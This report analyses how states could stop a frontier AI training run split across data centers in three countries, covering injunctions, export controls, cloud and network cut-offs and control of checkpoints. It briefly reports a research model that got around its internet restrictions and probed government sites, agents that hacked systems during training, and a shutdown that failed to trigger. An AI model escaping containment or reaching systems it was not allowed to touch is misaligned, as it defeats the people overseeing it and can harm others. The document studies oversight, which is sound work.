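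A separate federal process for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June, is also voluntary. Its framework was still unpublished in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. This makes it hard to tell what the government does when a review goes badly.

Companies can stop their own training. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) also reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, a newsletter post on the proposed rules, that OpenAI disclosed it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Both companies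 chose when to stop and could choose when to resume.

Amodei also wants a government to be able to block training runs. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a power to block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei's November essay, as Stanton quotes it, extends this to training: the government should be able to block releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

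According to Parekh, Amodei would rather have a qualified agency block models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safeguards than cap computing power. Parekh argues that this blocking power, together with mandatory testing, comes close to a licence to train. The comparison seems fair, though a licence is usually granted before an activity starts, while an agency might discover a dangerous capability only halfway through a run.

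A capability threshold has an advantage in a multi-country run because a test of the model on day 60 would give the same result wherever the chips were. With a compute threshold, A's regulator would miss half the example run if it counted only the computing done in A. But to apply a capability threshold, the regulator would need access to a recent checkpoint, and its decision would have to name the developer and the model. If it named only the site in A, the other 50,000 chips could continue.

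The proposal doesn't yet resolve how such a decision would apply abroad. An American law could require an American developer to stop training at all its sites, and the next step would be getting the foreign operators to cooperate. A foreign developer that used one American site would be harder to stop. Parekh notes that Amodei's principles are also meant for state and non-US laws, so other countries could adopt a similar power over their own developers. Amodei also wants to block China's remote access to data centers, which would restrict who can use a site, whatever model they train there.

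David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for leading companies shaping their industry's regulation to serve their own interests, often at the expense of smaller rivals (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In September, he had argued that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears about AI were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

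The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable. Large developers can handle audits, legal costs and long approval procedures more easily than start-ups, and an agency that relied on their expertise might come to share their views. A threshold that applied only to frontier models would exempt most small companies, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

The one strength of Sacks's approach for sites abroad is that a developer that decides to stop can switch off its jobs in A, B and C at once, without asking whether one country's law applies in another. But the approach doesn't help a government that disagrees with the developer. Stanton quotes Amodei's objection that a single company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk. The example has the same problem on a smaller scale. If C considers the run dangerous and the developer doesn't, voluntary commitments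 made in A give C no way to stop the other 80,000 chips.

Amodei's plan would need a new law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

The table compares the instruments. If a law belongs to one country, the last column assumes that country hosts one of the three sites.

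| Instrument | Stage | What it names | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Once the model is on the EU market; some duties may begin in training | Developer and model | None directly; it can restrict sales in the EU |
| GDPR, Article 58 | During training | A company's use of personal data | Any site where the company processes the data, if the GDPR applies to it |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Duties during training and use, but apparently no power to halt | Developer | None |
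| SB 1047, developer's duty (vetoed) | Training and use | Developer and model | All three |
| SB 1047, operator's duty (vetoed) | Training and use | Operator of a computing cluster | The operator's own site, if large enough |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Possibly training, after an emergency declaration | Property with a foreign interest | Mainly US sites; untested for training |
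| Defense Production Act | Possibly training | Materials, services and facilities | US sites; untested for a halt |
| Communications Act, Section 706 | Any stage, in war or under threat of war | Communication facilities | Links to the US site; chips keep running |
| Texas's SB 6 | Any stage, in a power shortage | Large electricity customers | New Texas sites of 75 megawatts or more |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Use; training unclear | Developer and model | Unclear |
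| China's generative AI rules | Once a service is open to the public | Service provider | None during training |
| China's research ethics rules | During development | Research project | Possibly all, if a Chinese organisation runs the project |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Any stage, in an emergency | Whatever activity the regulations prohibit | UK site |
| White House Accord | Training and deployment, voluntarily | Signatory companies | All three, if the company decides to stop |
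| Amodei's proposal | Training, internal use and release | Developer and model | All three for a US developer, if the law is written that way |

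## How far can one country's order reach the sites abroad?

Suppose country A passes a law that lets it halt a training run, and invokes the law on day 60. Its police can enter the data center in A and cut the power, but they have no authority in B and C, where half the chips are. A can also order the developer to stop its jobs in all three countries. The managers and engineers who can stop those jobs are in A, so they have good reason to obey.

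A state's order to a company can cover whatever the company controls abroad, but the state can enforce it only within its own borders. Its courts can fine the developer or jail a manager for disobeying, but they can't send anyone to switch off the chips in another country.

### Whom a court order binds

In the United States, a halt order could take the form of an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, provided they have actual notice of the order. The rule does not limit where these people act. If A were the United States, an injunction against the developer could cover a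 command that an engineer in A sends to a machine in B.

A US injunction would not cover everyone who might continue the run. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court said that courts may not use an injunction to punish people who act independently and whose rights no court has decided. A data center operator in country B that knowingly kept running the developer's job might well count as acting in concert with the developer. An operator that continued training a copy of the model for its own purposes, without the developer's help, would have a better claim to independence. Even if the injunction did cover an operator, it would have little effect unless a US court had authority over the operator and some way to punish it.

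Rule 65(d) also requires the order to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. An order to "stop training" would leave unclear whether the developer may restart from a checkpoint next week or lend its engineers to a partner in B, so a careful order would forbid both. The statute behind the order would also need to make clear that it applies abroad, because US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

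### Google v. Equustek

The best-known dispute over a worldwide order of this kind concerned search results. Equustek, a Canadian hardware company, accused a former distributor of unlawfully selling Equustek's intellectual property through websites. Google agreed to remove certain pages from google.ca, but the Canadian courts thought this was not enough and ordered Google to stop listing the websites anywhere in the world. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order 7–2 on 28 June 2017, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court of Canada grants worldwide injunction* (2017).

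In *Google v Equustek*, the court reasoned that a judge with authority over a person can restrain that person's conduct "anywhere in the world" if the order would not work otherwise, as quoted in SCL's *Global Orders and Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*. The court also considered how easily Google could comply. Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect* notes that Google had to make changes only where it controlled its search engine and could still ask the Canadian courts to vary the order.

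Google instead asked a US court to block enforcement of the order in the United States. The US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked it in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017). Fenwick's *California Court Holds That Orders Demanding Global De-indexing Threaten Free Speech* describes the ruling as an early setback for global injunctions. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court found that Google probably qualified for immunity under Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for other people's content.

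Google then took the American ruling back to British Columbia, where the court kept its order in place in 2018. The court reasoned that restricting a company's rights is different from requiring it to break the law. The American court had found that Google was free to list the websites, but no American law required it to.

Neither country's courts could overrule the other's, so the Canadian order still applied to a company with a large business in Canada, but Equustek couldn't enforce it in American courts. Country C in the example is in a position like Canada's, since it hosts part of the developer's business but not its headquarters. If the developer owned its chips in C, C could threaten to seize them unless training stopped in A and B too. Epoch AI's study puts hardware prices at about $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack, so 20,000 chips would be worth around $800 million.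 The threat of losing them is serious, but a developer close to finishing a valuable model might accept the loss.

The American ruling is weaker evidence about training than about search results, because Section 230 would not protect a training run. A developer that wanted A's courts to block an order from C would need another argument. But a government enforcing its own safety law might get less help abroad than Equustek did, because courts are generally reluctant to enforce another state's regulatory orders and fines. No court has yet decided whether one country can order a developer to stop a training run worldwide.

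### Ordering the developer to stop every site

Only an order to the developer can cover all three sites regardless of who owns them. Country A can use such an order most easily because it has authority over the developer's headquarters and most of its staff. Countries B and C could try the same if the developer does business there, but their threats would be less effective.

An order to the developer can also work quickly. A US court can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. Once the developer knows of the order, it can stop its own jobs within minutes. If it obeys, the training stops regardless of how the run was designed. A 14-day stop at every site would move the end of the example run from day 100 to day 114. If only C's chips stopped for that long, the delay would be less than three days.

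OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a developer can stop its frontier training and start it again. On 20 September, one of its research models got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run the same day or soon after, and on 25 September it announced a wider pause. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the pause covered training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

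During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The run for the model involved in the incident stopped permanently, and OpenAI planned to replace it with a new one that included more work on alignment, which means making the model behave as intended.

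An earlier slowdown shows that a developer can also stop some of its work and continue the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs continued, and restarted research jobs case by case as they met new security requirements. In early September, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training.

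These pauses are good evidence that stopping is technically possible, but weaker evidence about halt orders, because the companies chose to stop, kept control of their checkpoints and decided when to resume. The accounts of OpenAI's pause also do not identify which sites stopped or whether any were outside the United States. Technically, a border makes little difference to a command that a developer sends to its own machines.

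The September incident also showed that a planned stop can fail. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, or about 450 training steps in the example, until someone stopped it by hand. That delay would hardly matter to a government worried about what a model might be able to do next month, but it could matter a great deal if the model were attacking other computers. A government that intended to rely on a planned stop would need to test it beforehand, including the manual stop at each foreign site.

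Country A would also need a way to check that the run stayed stopped. Training had been running again for three weeks when Reuters reported it on 23 October. An outsider who sees only a data center's power use can't easily tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or doing permitted work, so A might have to rely on the developer's own records for the sites in countries B and C.

### Ordering whoever runs the coordinator to stop it

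An order to the coordinator's operators can stop chips in several countries, even if it doesn't name those chips. In the example, the coordinator's servers and operators are all in A, so A could send officers to seize the servers if the operators refused. In another run, engineers in A might manage a coordinator on servers in B. A could order the engineers to halt the run but would need B's help to seize the servers.

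Shutting down the coordinator stops a synchronous run almost at once, but Decoupled DiLoCo's learners might continue separately. Whichever method the run uses, a spare coordinator in B could defeat the order more completely if people there had a recent checkpoint and the access needed to take over.

Seizing the coordinator first could be a mistake, because cutting its power would deprive A of the easiest way to send a stop command to B and C. A better order would require the operators to stop the jobs at every site, confirm that they had stopped, and cancel the passwords and keys that would let someone restart them. The operators could then shut down the coordinator. This might take minutes or hours instead of seconds, but it would leave fewer chips training without supervision.

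### Ordering a cloud company to cut off the customer

If the developer rents its chips, a cloud company may be able to stop the run without the developer's cooperation. If one company headquartered in A operates all three sites, it can probably suspend the developer's account and end the developer's jobs everywhere within minutes of identifying them. That would stop the run under any training design, because every site would lose its chips at once.

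The company could also be based in a fourth country, D, which hosts no part of the run. D would have no site to inspect and no authority over the developer, but it might still be able to stop more chips than A, B or C could each stop within its own borders.

An order to the cloud company has less effect when the developer uses several suppliers. If the developer owned the site in A and rented the other two from the cloud company, the order would remove 50,000 chips from the run. The run could continue on the 50,000 in A using elastic data parallelism or Decoupled DiLoCo.

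An injunction against the developer might not automatically bind the cloud company. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* (reproduced by CounselStack), publishers asked a US court to extend an injunction to service providers that held or received money from the defendants' sales. Under Rule 65(d), those providers would have to qualify as agents or as people acting in concert with a defendant, because the rule does not list service providers separately. A state that wanted a quick shutdown would do better to order the cloud company directly, under a law that covered the company.

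A cloud company willing to obey a halt order may not control everything at its foreign sites. A local partner might own the building and employ the technicians, while the cloud company supplies the software and manages customer accounts. The company could lock the developer out, but the partner could still keep the chips running or restart them with other software. A developer that rented chips through several resellers would also be harder to cut off, because the company has to know who the customer is.

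### Blocking the traffic between sites

Any country that the connections between the sites pass through could try to block them, including a country with a cable landing station but no training site. Its government would usually need to order a network operator to act. The operator could disconnect a dedicated fibre connection within minutes, but blocking one customer's traffic on a shared network would take more work.

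A synchronous or pipeline run would stop within about one step. The developer would struggle to hide a replacement connection, since synchronous training in the example would use almost a tenth of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

Under Decoupled DiLoCo, C's two learners together would send about 66 gigabits per second, roughly 1/3,000 of the MAREA cable's capacity. The developer could encrypt that traffic and route it through another country. Someone could also carry drives between the sites, but if they exchanged results once a day, the learners would run 4,320 steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in the main DiLoCo experiments.

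If the block did work, a low-communication run would split into separate runs, though someone might first have to configure the software to run without the other sites. Any site with a full copy of the model, enough text, and people to manage the training could continue with its own version.

The table shows how much computing would have gone into each version by day 100 if no time were lost after day 60. The totals include the 6 million chip-days that all versions share up to that day.

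| Connections blocked on day 60 | Separate runs | Share of the planned computing by day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| C from A and B | A and B together; C alone | 92%; 68% |
| B from A and C | A and C together; B alone | 88%; 72% |
| A from B and C | A alone; B and C together | 80%; 80% |
| All three from each other | A alone; B alone; C alone | 80%; 72%; 68% |

If country A blocked its links to the other countries, the result could be two models, each trained with 80 percent of the planned computing, instead of one fully trained model. The 80 percent figure slightly overstates their quality if smaller batches or reused text make training less efficient. Still, anyone worried about what the model could do at 80 percent would have two such models to worry about.

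Blocking traffic is therefore most useful against synchronous and pipeline runs, or as a temporary measure while officials find and shut down each site. If C already knew where a data center was, it would gain little from blocking traffic, since cutting the power would stop the chips there whatever the training method.

### Setting conditions in export licences

An exporting country can set conditions before chips leave. The US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced AI chips and can attach conditions to a licence, so the United States may have influence over a foreign site even if it hosts no part of the run. In its security approach for "OpenAI for Countries", its programme of overseas partnerships, OpenAI says it works with US officials, including those who oversee export controls, to meet security and compliance standards.

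Withdrawing permission on day 60 would be a slow way to stop the run. The government could immediately forbid further deliveries, and perhaps repairs, but the chips already in B and C would still work. At the failure rate in Google's simulations, about 11 percent of the 50,000 foreign chips would fail over the next 40 days. Even if B and C could not repair or replace any of them, the run would finish only about a day late, provided the software could rearrange the remaining chips efficiently.

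A condition written into the export licence in advance could work much faster. It could require the foreign operator to identify large training jobs, keep records for inspectors, and stop a job within an hour of receiving an order. The operator would have accepted these duties to get the chips. The exporting state would still depend on the operator to carry them out, but it could threaten to withhold future chips and software updates if the operator refused. That threat would be weaker against a company that already had all the chips it needed, or could buy them elsewhere, than against one planning to expand.

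Low-communication training makes chip licensing easier to avoid, because Google's method can combine different generations of chips in one run. A developer could put older chips, or chips from a supplier outside the licensing system, at another site and drop the restricted site from the run. An elastic synchronous run could also drop the site, but mixing fast and slow chips would slow it more unless the developer adjusted each site's share of the training text.

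### Can the developer's home state stop everything?

A is in a strong position to halt the run abroad without sending anyone across a border if it is home to the developer, the cloud company and the chip exporter, as the United States often would be. The developer's staff have the code and the keys, and the managers who could authorise a restart are within reach of A's courts. A can punish them if they restart the run from abroad, and can order the cloud company to block anyone else from using the account. Operators in B and C might also obey, to protect their future supply of chips.

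In June, Anthropic obeyed a broad US order by switching off two models for every customer. Under the penalty proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that ignored a shutdown order throughout the example's last 40 days would owe up to $800 million. A large company might be able to pay that, but its managers would also have to consider contempt of court, lost government contracts and investors' reactions.

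A's order may fail at a foreign site whose local operator is independent in practice. Suppose B's sovereign wealth fund owns the data center in B, a local company employs the technicians, and the run uses data parallelism, so the site has a full copy of the model. If B wants the training to continue, it can keep the power on, refuse entry to A's officials, and order the local company to ignore A. A's courts could do little to a company with no staff, property or customers in A, and state ownership of the data center would make enforcement even harder.

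B could also forbid the developer itself to shut down the site. The developer could not then obey both countries. This conflict would be more direct than the one Google faced, because no American law had required Google to list the websites. In practice, the staff in A would probably obey A and the technicians in B would obey B, and the run would finish before the remaining legal arguments were settled.

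To defy the order and continue the run, B would need the code, keys, staff and coordinator for a restart. With only its own 30,000 chips, it would take another 133 days to complete the remaining work, finishing on day 193. If C joined it, they could finish on day 140. A's order would probably delay even a well-prepared host state, and one that had supplied only land and electricity might never be able to restart the run.

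The developer's home government can probably stop the developer from training the model, but it can't be sure that nobody abroad will continue from a copy. It also has to be willing to stop the run. On the weekend when OpenAI's pause made the news, Condon reported President Trump's view that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A foreign government worried about an American run could not count on the United States to stop it, even though the United States has the most leverage.

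## Which state's order governs the checkpoints?

A halt leaves copies of the partly trained model behind, possibly in all three countries of the example, so a government that wants a lasting stop has to deal with those copies too. No court has decided which country's order prevails when orders about a partly trained model conflict, and no law in force seems to settle the question.

### Where the copies are

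If the run is data-parallel and each of the example's ten groups of chips holds a full copy of the model, A has five live copies, B has three and C has two. A site holds only part of the model if the run uses pipeline parallelism, or if the developer spreads the weights over several sites, as Li and colleagues describe for Meta's buildings.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner has a full copy of the model, and the syncer, which merges the learners' results, has the official merged version. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each learner's servers also copy the updated model into their ordinary memory after every step. An inspector who disconnected only the training chips would leave that copy in the servers' memory.

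All these live copies are in working memory and disappear when the power goes off, while saved checkpoints stay on disk. The table shows what would remain if one country erased everything on its soil and the other sites stayed powered. It assumes that all the saved checkpoints and the whole syncer are in A.

| Design | Left after A erases its copies | Left after C erases its copies |
|---|---|---|
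| Data parallelism with full copies | Five live copies in B and C | Eight live copies in A and B, and the saved checkpoints |
| Pipeline parallelism | Half the layers, in B and C | The layers in A and B, and complete saved checkpoints |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Five slightly different live copies in B and C | Eight live copies, the merged version and the saved checkpoints |

State A can destroy the model by acting only on its own territory under pipeline parallelism, but not under the other two designs. State C can't do so under any of the three. If the developer also kept a checkpoint in State B, A couldn't destroy the model under pipeline parallelism either.

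A model can leave a country quickly, especially if the recipient only wants to use it, not train it further. In the example, the full-precision weights and optimizer state take up 12 terabytes, or 14 if the developer also saves the 2-byte weights that the chips compute with.

| What someone copies | Size | Time at 5 gigabits per second | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 53 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
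| Full-precision weights and optimizer state | 12 terabytes | 5.3 hours | 16 minutes |
| All of these | 14 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 19 minutes |

A may be able to erase copies abroad through the developer, whose staff can delete files in B and C from A. This works if the developer obeys and nobody else has kept a copy. If the developer encrypts its saved checkpoints and keeps the only keys in A, destroying the keys would also make every saved copy useless, wherever it is. But the live copies in B and C would remain readable, because the chips need readable weights to train.

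Neither method lets A prove that every copy is gone. A single large hard drive can hold 12 terabytes, and copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A run that saved a checkpoint every 100 steps would also have written about 2,600 of them by day 60. The developer would probably have kept only some, but an order that named just the latest could leave intact one saved 33 minutes earlier.

A government can also freeze a copy, which means the holder must keep it but may not use it. Unlike deletion, a freeze is reversible. By day 60, training the model has used 6 million chip-days of computing, worth about $290 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A government that might later change its mind, or lose in court, has good reason to freeze the copies first.

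### Why no country can take its contribution back

Suppose C wants to withdraw from the run and demands that the developer remove whatever C's chips added to the model. The averaging formula may seem to allow this. If A, B and C contribute 50, 30 and 20 percent of each gradient, and the developer uses the simplest update rule, the weights after $T$ steps are

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( 0.5\,g_{A,t} + 0.3\,g_{B,t} + 0.2\,g_{C,t} \right)$$

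C's gradients form a separate term, but adding them up and subtracting them would not remove all of C's influence. From the second step onwards, A and B computed their own gradients, $g_{A,t}$ and $g_{B,t}$, using weights that C had already helped to change.

A model with a single weight shows the problem. The weight starts at 0, and two sites, A and C, have equal shares. A weight of 10 would best predict A's text, and a weight of 20 would best predict C's. Each site's gradient is the current weight minus that site's best value, and the learning rate is 0.5.

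In the first step, A's and C's gradients are −10 and −20, which average −15, so the weight rises to 7.5. In the second step they are −2.5 and −12.5, and the weight rises to 11.25. C's gradients account for 8.125 of that. Subtracting them leaves 3.125, and doubling the result to make up for A's half share gives 6.25. But if A had trained alone, the weight would have gone from 0 to 5 and then to 7.5. The subtraction gives the wrong answer because C's first gradient moved the weight, which changed A's second gradient.

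The contributions can't be separated this way after 259,000 steps in a model with a trillion weights. The developer wouldn't have the necessary records either, since C's gradients alone would fill about 520,000 terabytes. Low-communication training has the same problem, because each site starts the next round from weights that include the other sites' changes. Researchers have methods for making a model forget particular material, but these methods only change how the model behaves and don't recover the weights it would have had without C.

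The reliable way to remove C's contribution is to go back to a checkpoint from before C contributed. If C objected only to the work done since day 40, the developer could return to that day's checkpoint and continue in A and B. The run would end on day 135, compared with day 110 if C simply left. If C had taken part from the first step, the developer would have to start again and, with 80,000 chips, would finish on day 185.

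C therefore can't claim a fifth of the model based on its contribution. It can claim either the whole file or nothing, and so can A and B.

### The place of storage and the people in control

A country's most practical basis for authority over a checkpoint is that a copy is stored on its territory. Without foreign help, its police can seize the drives and its courts can order the data center to keep or erase them.

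Location is an unstable basis for authority, though. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, a developer could move the weights abroad in the time an official takes to sign in at the data center. Storage software may also automatically copy files to several places or split one file between them. A country could then gain authority over a model because of a setting that nobody at the developer had thought about.

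A government can instead claim authority over whoever controls the copy, wherever the copy is stored. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, a provider subject to US law must hand over customer data in its possession, custody or control in response to a valid demand, even if the data is stored abroad. The act covers disclosing evidence and does not authorize anyone to delete a model, but a law on checkpoints could use similar wording.

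In the example, both grounds apply to the same copy because the drives are in B and the people with the passwords are in A. A can order its residents to erase the copy, B can order the data center to protect it, and neither order is obviously invalid.

### Export control of weights

An export control law requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. If the law covers model weights, the exporting country can decide who may receive a checkpoint, and it may still claim authority over the checkpoint after it has left the country.

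The United States wrote such a rule in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which created category 4E091 for model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the category covered closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example's day-60 checkpoint would apparently have been just below that threshold.

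The rule's text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, also set conditions for companies that wanted general approval to run data centers with controlled chips abroad:

- They could not train a covered model, even in part, outside a list of allied countries without permission.
- They could store its weights only in the listed countries, or in secure facilities elsewhere that companies from those countries owned or operated. China and other countries under US arms embargoes were excluded.
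- They had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection.

The words "in whole or in part" in the first condition would have affected multi-country runs. If C was not on the list, even its fifth of the training would have needed American permission.

The United States never enforced the rule. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and the withdrawal took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed category 4E091. American law now has no listed category specifically for model weights. Exporting unlisted technology usually requires no licence, except to certain countries or users, or for certain uses.

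The government can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown calls the use of these powers novel and notes that the letter required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

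The main legal dispute was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that it probably doesn't, because the user gets an answer to a prompt but never sees the weights. The department had long taken the same view of remote software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that sending code abroad or offering it for download there counted as an export, but letting foreigners use software on an American server did not.

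That history makes an export order on a checkpoint easier to defend than the June directive. Copying 12 terabytes from A to B gives someone in B the model itself, and the Harvard essay accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology. An order could also keep the developer's foreign engineers in A away from the checkpoint, because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country.

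Some objections would remain even if A sent the weights themselves. American law defines technology by its use in developing, producing or using some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter never named that item. Weights might also count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June. The government withdrew the directive a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

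The directive shows how quickly and selectively a government can use this kind of power. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and that the models were offline for 18 days. During that period, a letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A government could similarly distinguish between sites, letting the developer send a checkpoint to B but not to C.

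European and Chinese rules are even less specific about weights. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers electronic transfers of listed software and technology out of the EU, but its list doesn't appear to include model weights. National authorities can require a licence for unlisted items in some cases, such as when an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Most transfers between EU countries need no licence, so if B and C were both members, these rules would rarely stop a checkpoint from moving between them.

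In 2020 China added personalised recommendation systems and some technologies for interacting with AI, such as speech recognition, to its catalogue of technologies whose export it restricts. A large language model might fall under one of these entries, though they describe techniques rather than the weights of a particular model. China's Export Control Law also allows temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years, which would be long enough to hold a checkpoint until it was outdated. Neither the EU nor China appears to have publicly applied its export rules to a checkpoint from an unfinished run.

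### The origin of the chips

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have let the United States claim authority over weights that had never been in the country. It covered weights produced abroad in a facility that contained controlled AI chips, if the model was above the threshold. Since American export rules cover most advanced AI chips, the United States could have claimed authority over the finished model in the example even if the developer was foreign and A, B and C were all outside the United States. The rule also covered later versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones.

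This is the broadest ground that any government has put into a rule for weights, and one of the easiest to dispute. A chip's country of origin usually has no authority over what the owner makes with it. The claim is broader still because no one can separate what each chip contributed to the model. If only C's 20,000 chips were American, the United States would have to claim the whole model or none of it. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and American allies objected to the rule as a whole before the government dropped it.

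Since November, the chip's origin has affected who may use the chip, but no longer who may have the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a data center with controlled chips provides a large amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and every site in the example has far more.

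Unusually for an export rule, this one counts linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The data centers in a multi-country run fit that description well. If the example's developer were Chinese, its foreign sites with American chips could need licences even if each had only a few hundred chips. But the licence covers computing on the chips, so the rule would give the United States no direct authority over a checkpoint from training that had already happened.

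### The market, and orders to delete a model

A country where the developer sells its models can threaten to exclude them from its market, but this doesn't give it authority over an unreleased checkpoint in another country. The country has a stronger claim if the developer broke its laws while building the model. In such cases, regulators have made companies delete the model itself.

The best-known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2021 it finalised a settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition without asking most of its users and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos and videos.

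The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from biometric information collected through the app, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which thought the settlement was the FTC's first of this kind. Under that wording, the FTC didn't have to show how much of a model came from the photos, because any part was enough. The definition also didn't distinguish between American and foreign users.

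In 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms or products developed from them, and instruct third parties to do the same. The HIPAA Journal reports that the company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, and 60 days to identify the third parties that had received them and send those instructions.

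The instruction to third parties would be useful in an order to the example's developer. A could require the developer to delete its own copies, tell the operators in B and C to delete theirs, and report who had received a copy. But the deadlines in the Rite Aid order would be far too long for a halt, since someone could copy the 12-terabyte checkpoint about 200 times in 45 days at 5 gigabits per second. The order also required Rite Aid only to give the instruction. A third party abroad could ignore the instruction unless a contract or its own country's law required it to obey.

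These settlements are good precedents for ordering a company to delete a model, but weak ones for deciding which country's order prevails. Both companies were American and agreed to the terms. The models recognised faces and cost far less to develop than a frontier model, and no foreign government is known to have wanted to keep them. The FTC acted because of how the companies had obtained and used data. A government would probably need a new law to order a lawfully trained model deleted for being dangerous.

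### A orders deletion and B orders preservation

Suppose that on day 60 State A orders the developer to erase every copy of the model. State B is investigating whether the model broke into computers during training and orders all copies in its territory to be preserved as evidence.

Companies have faced similar conflicts over other data. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, even where privacy law might require deletion. A foreign prohibition doesn't necessarily excuse a company from obeying a court order. In a 1987 case about a French law against handing evidence to foreign courts, the US Supreme Court said that such laws don't take away an American court's power to order disclosure, and told judges to weigh both countries' interests. A court dealing with a checkpoint might also weigh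 those interests, but another country's court could reach the opposite result.

In practice, whether B can preserve its copy may depend on timing. If the developer's staff in A erase it before B's order arrives, B has nothing left to preserve. No one in A can erase the drives remotely if B's officials disconnect them first. B should also have someone save a checkpoint before the power goes off, because its three live copies would otherwise be lost. C has given no order in this case, so the developer can erase the copies there without breaking C's law.

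Under data parallelism, a preserved copy in B is a complete model, and A would have to trust B not to use it. Under pipeline parallelism, B would have only 30 percent of the layers. Investigators might learn something from those layers, but no one could run them as a model.

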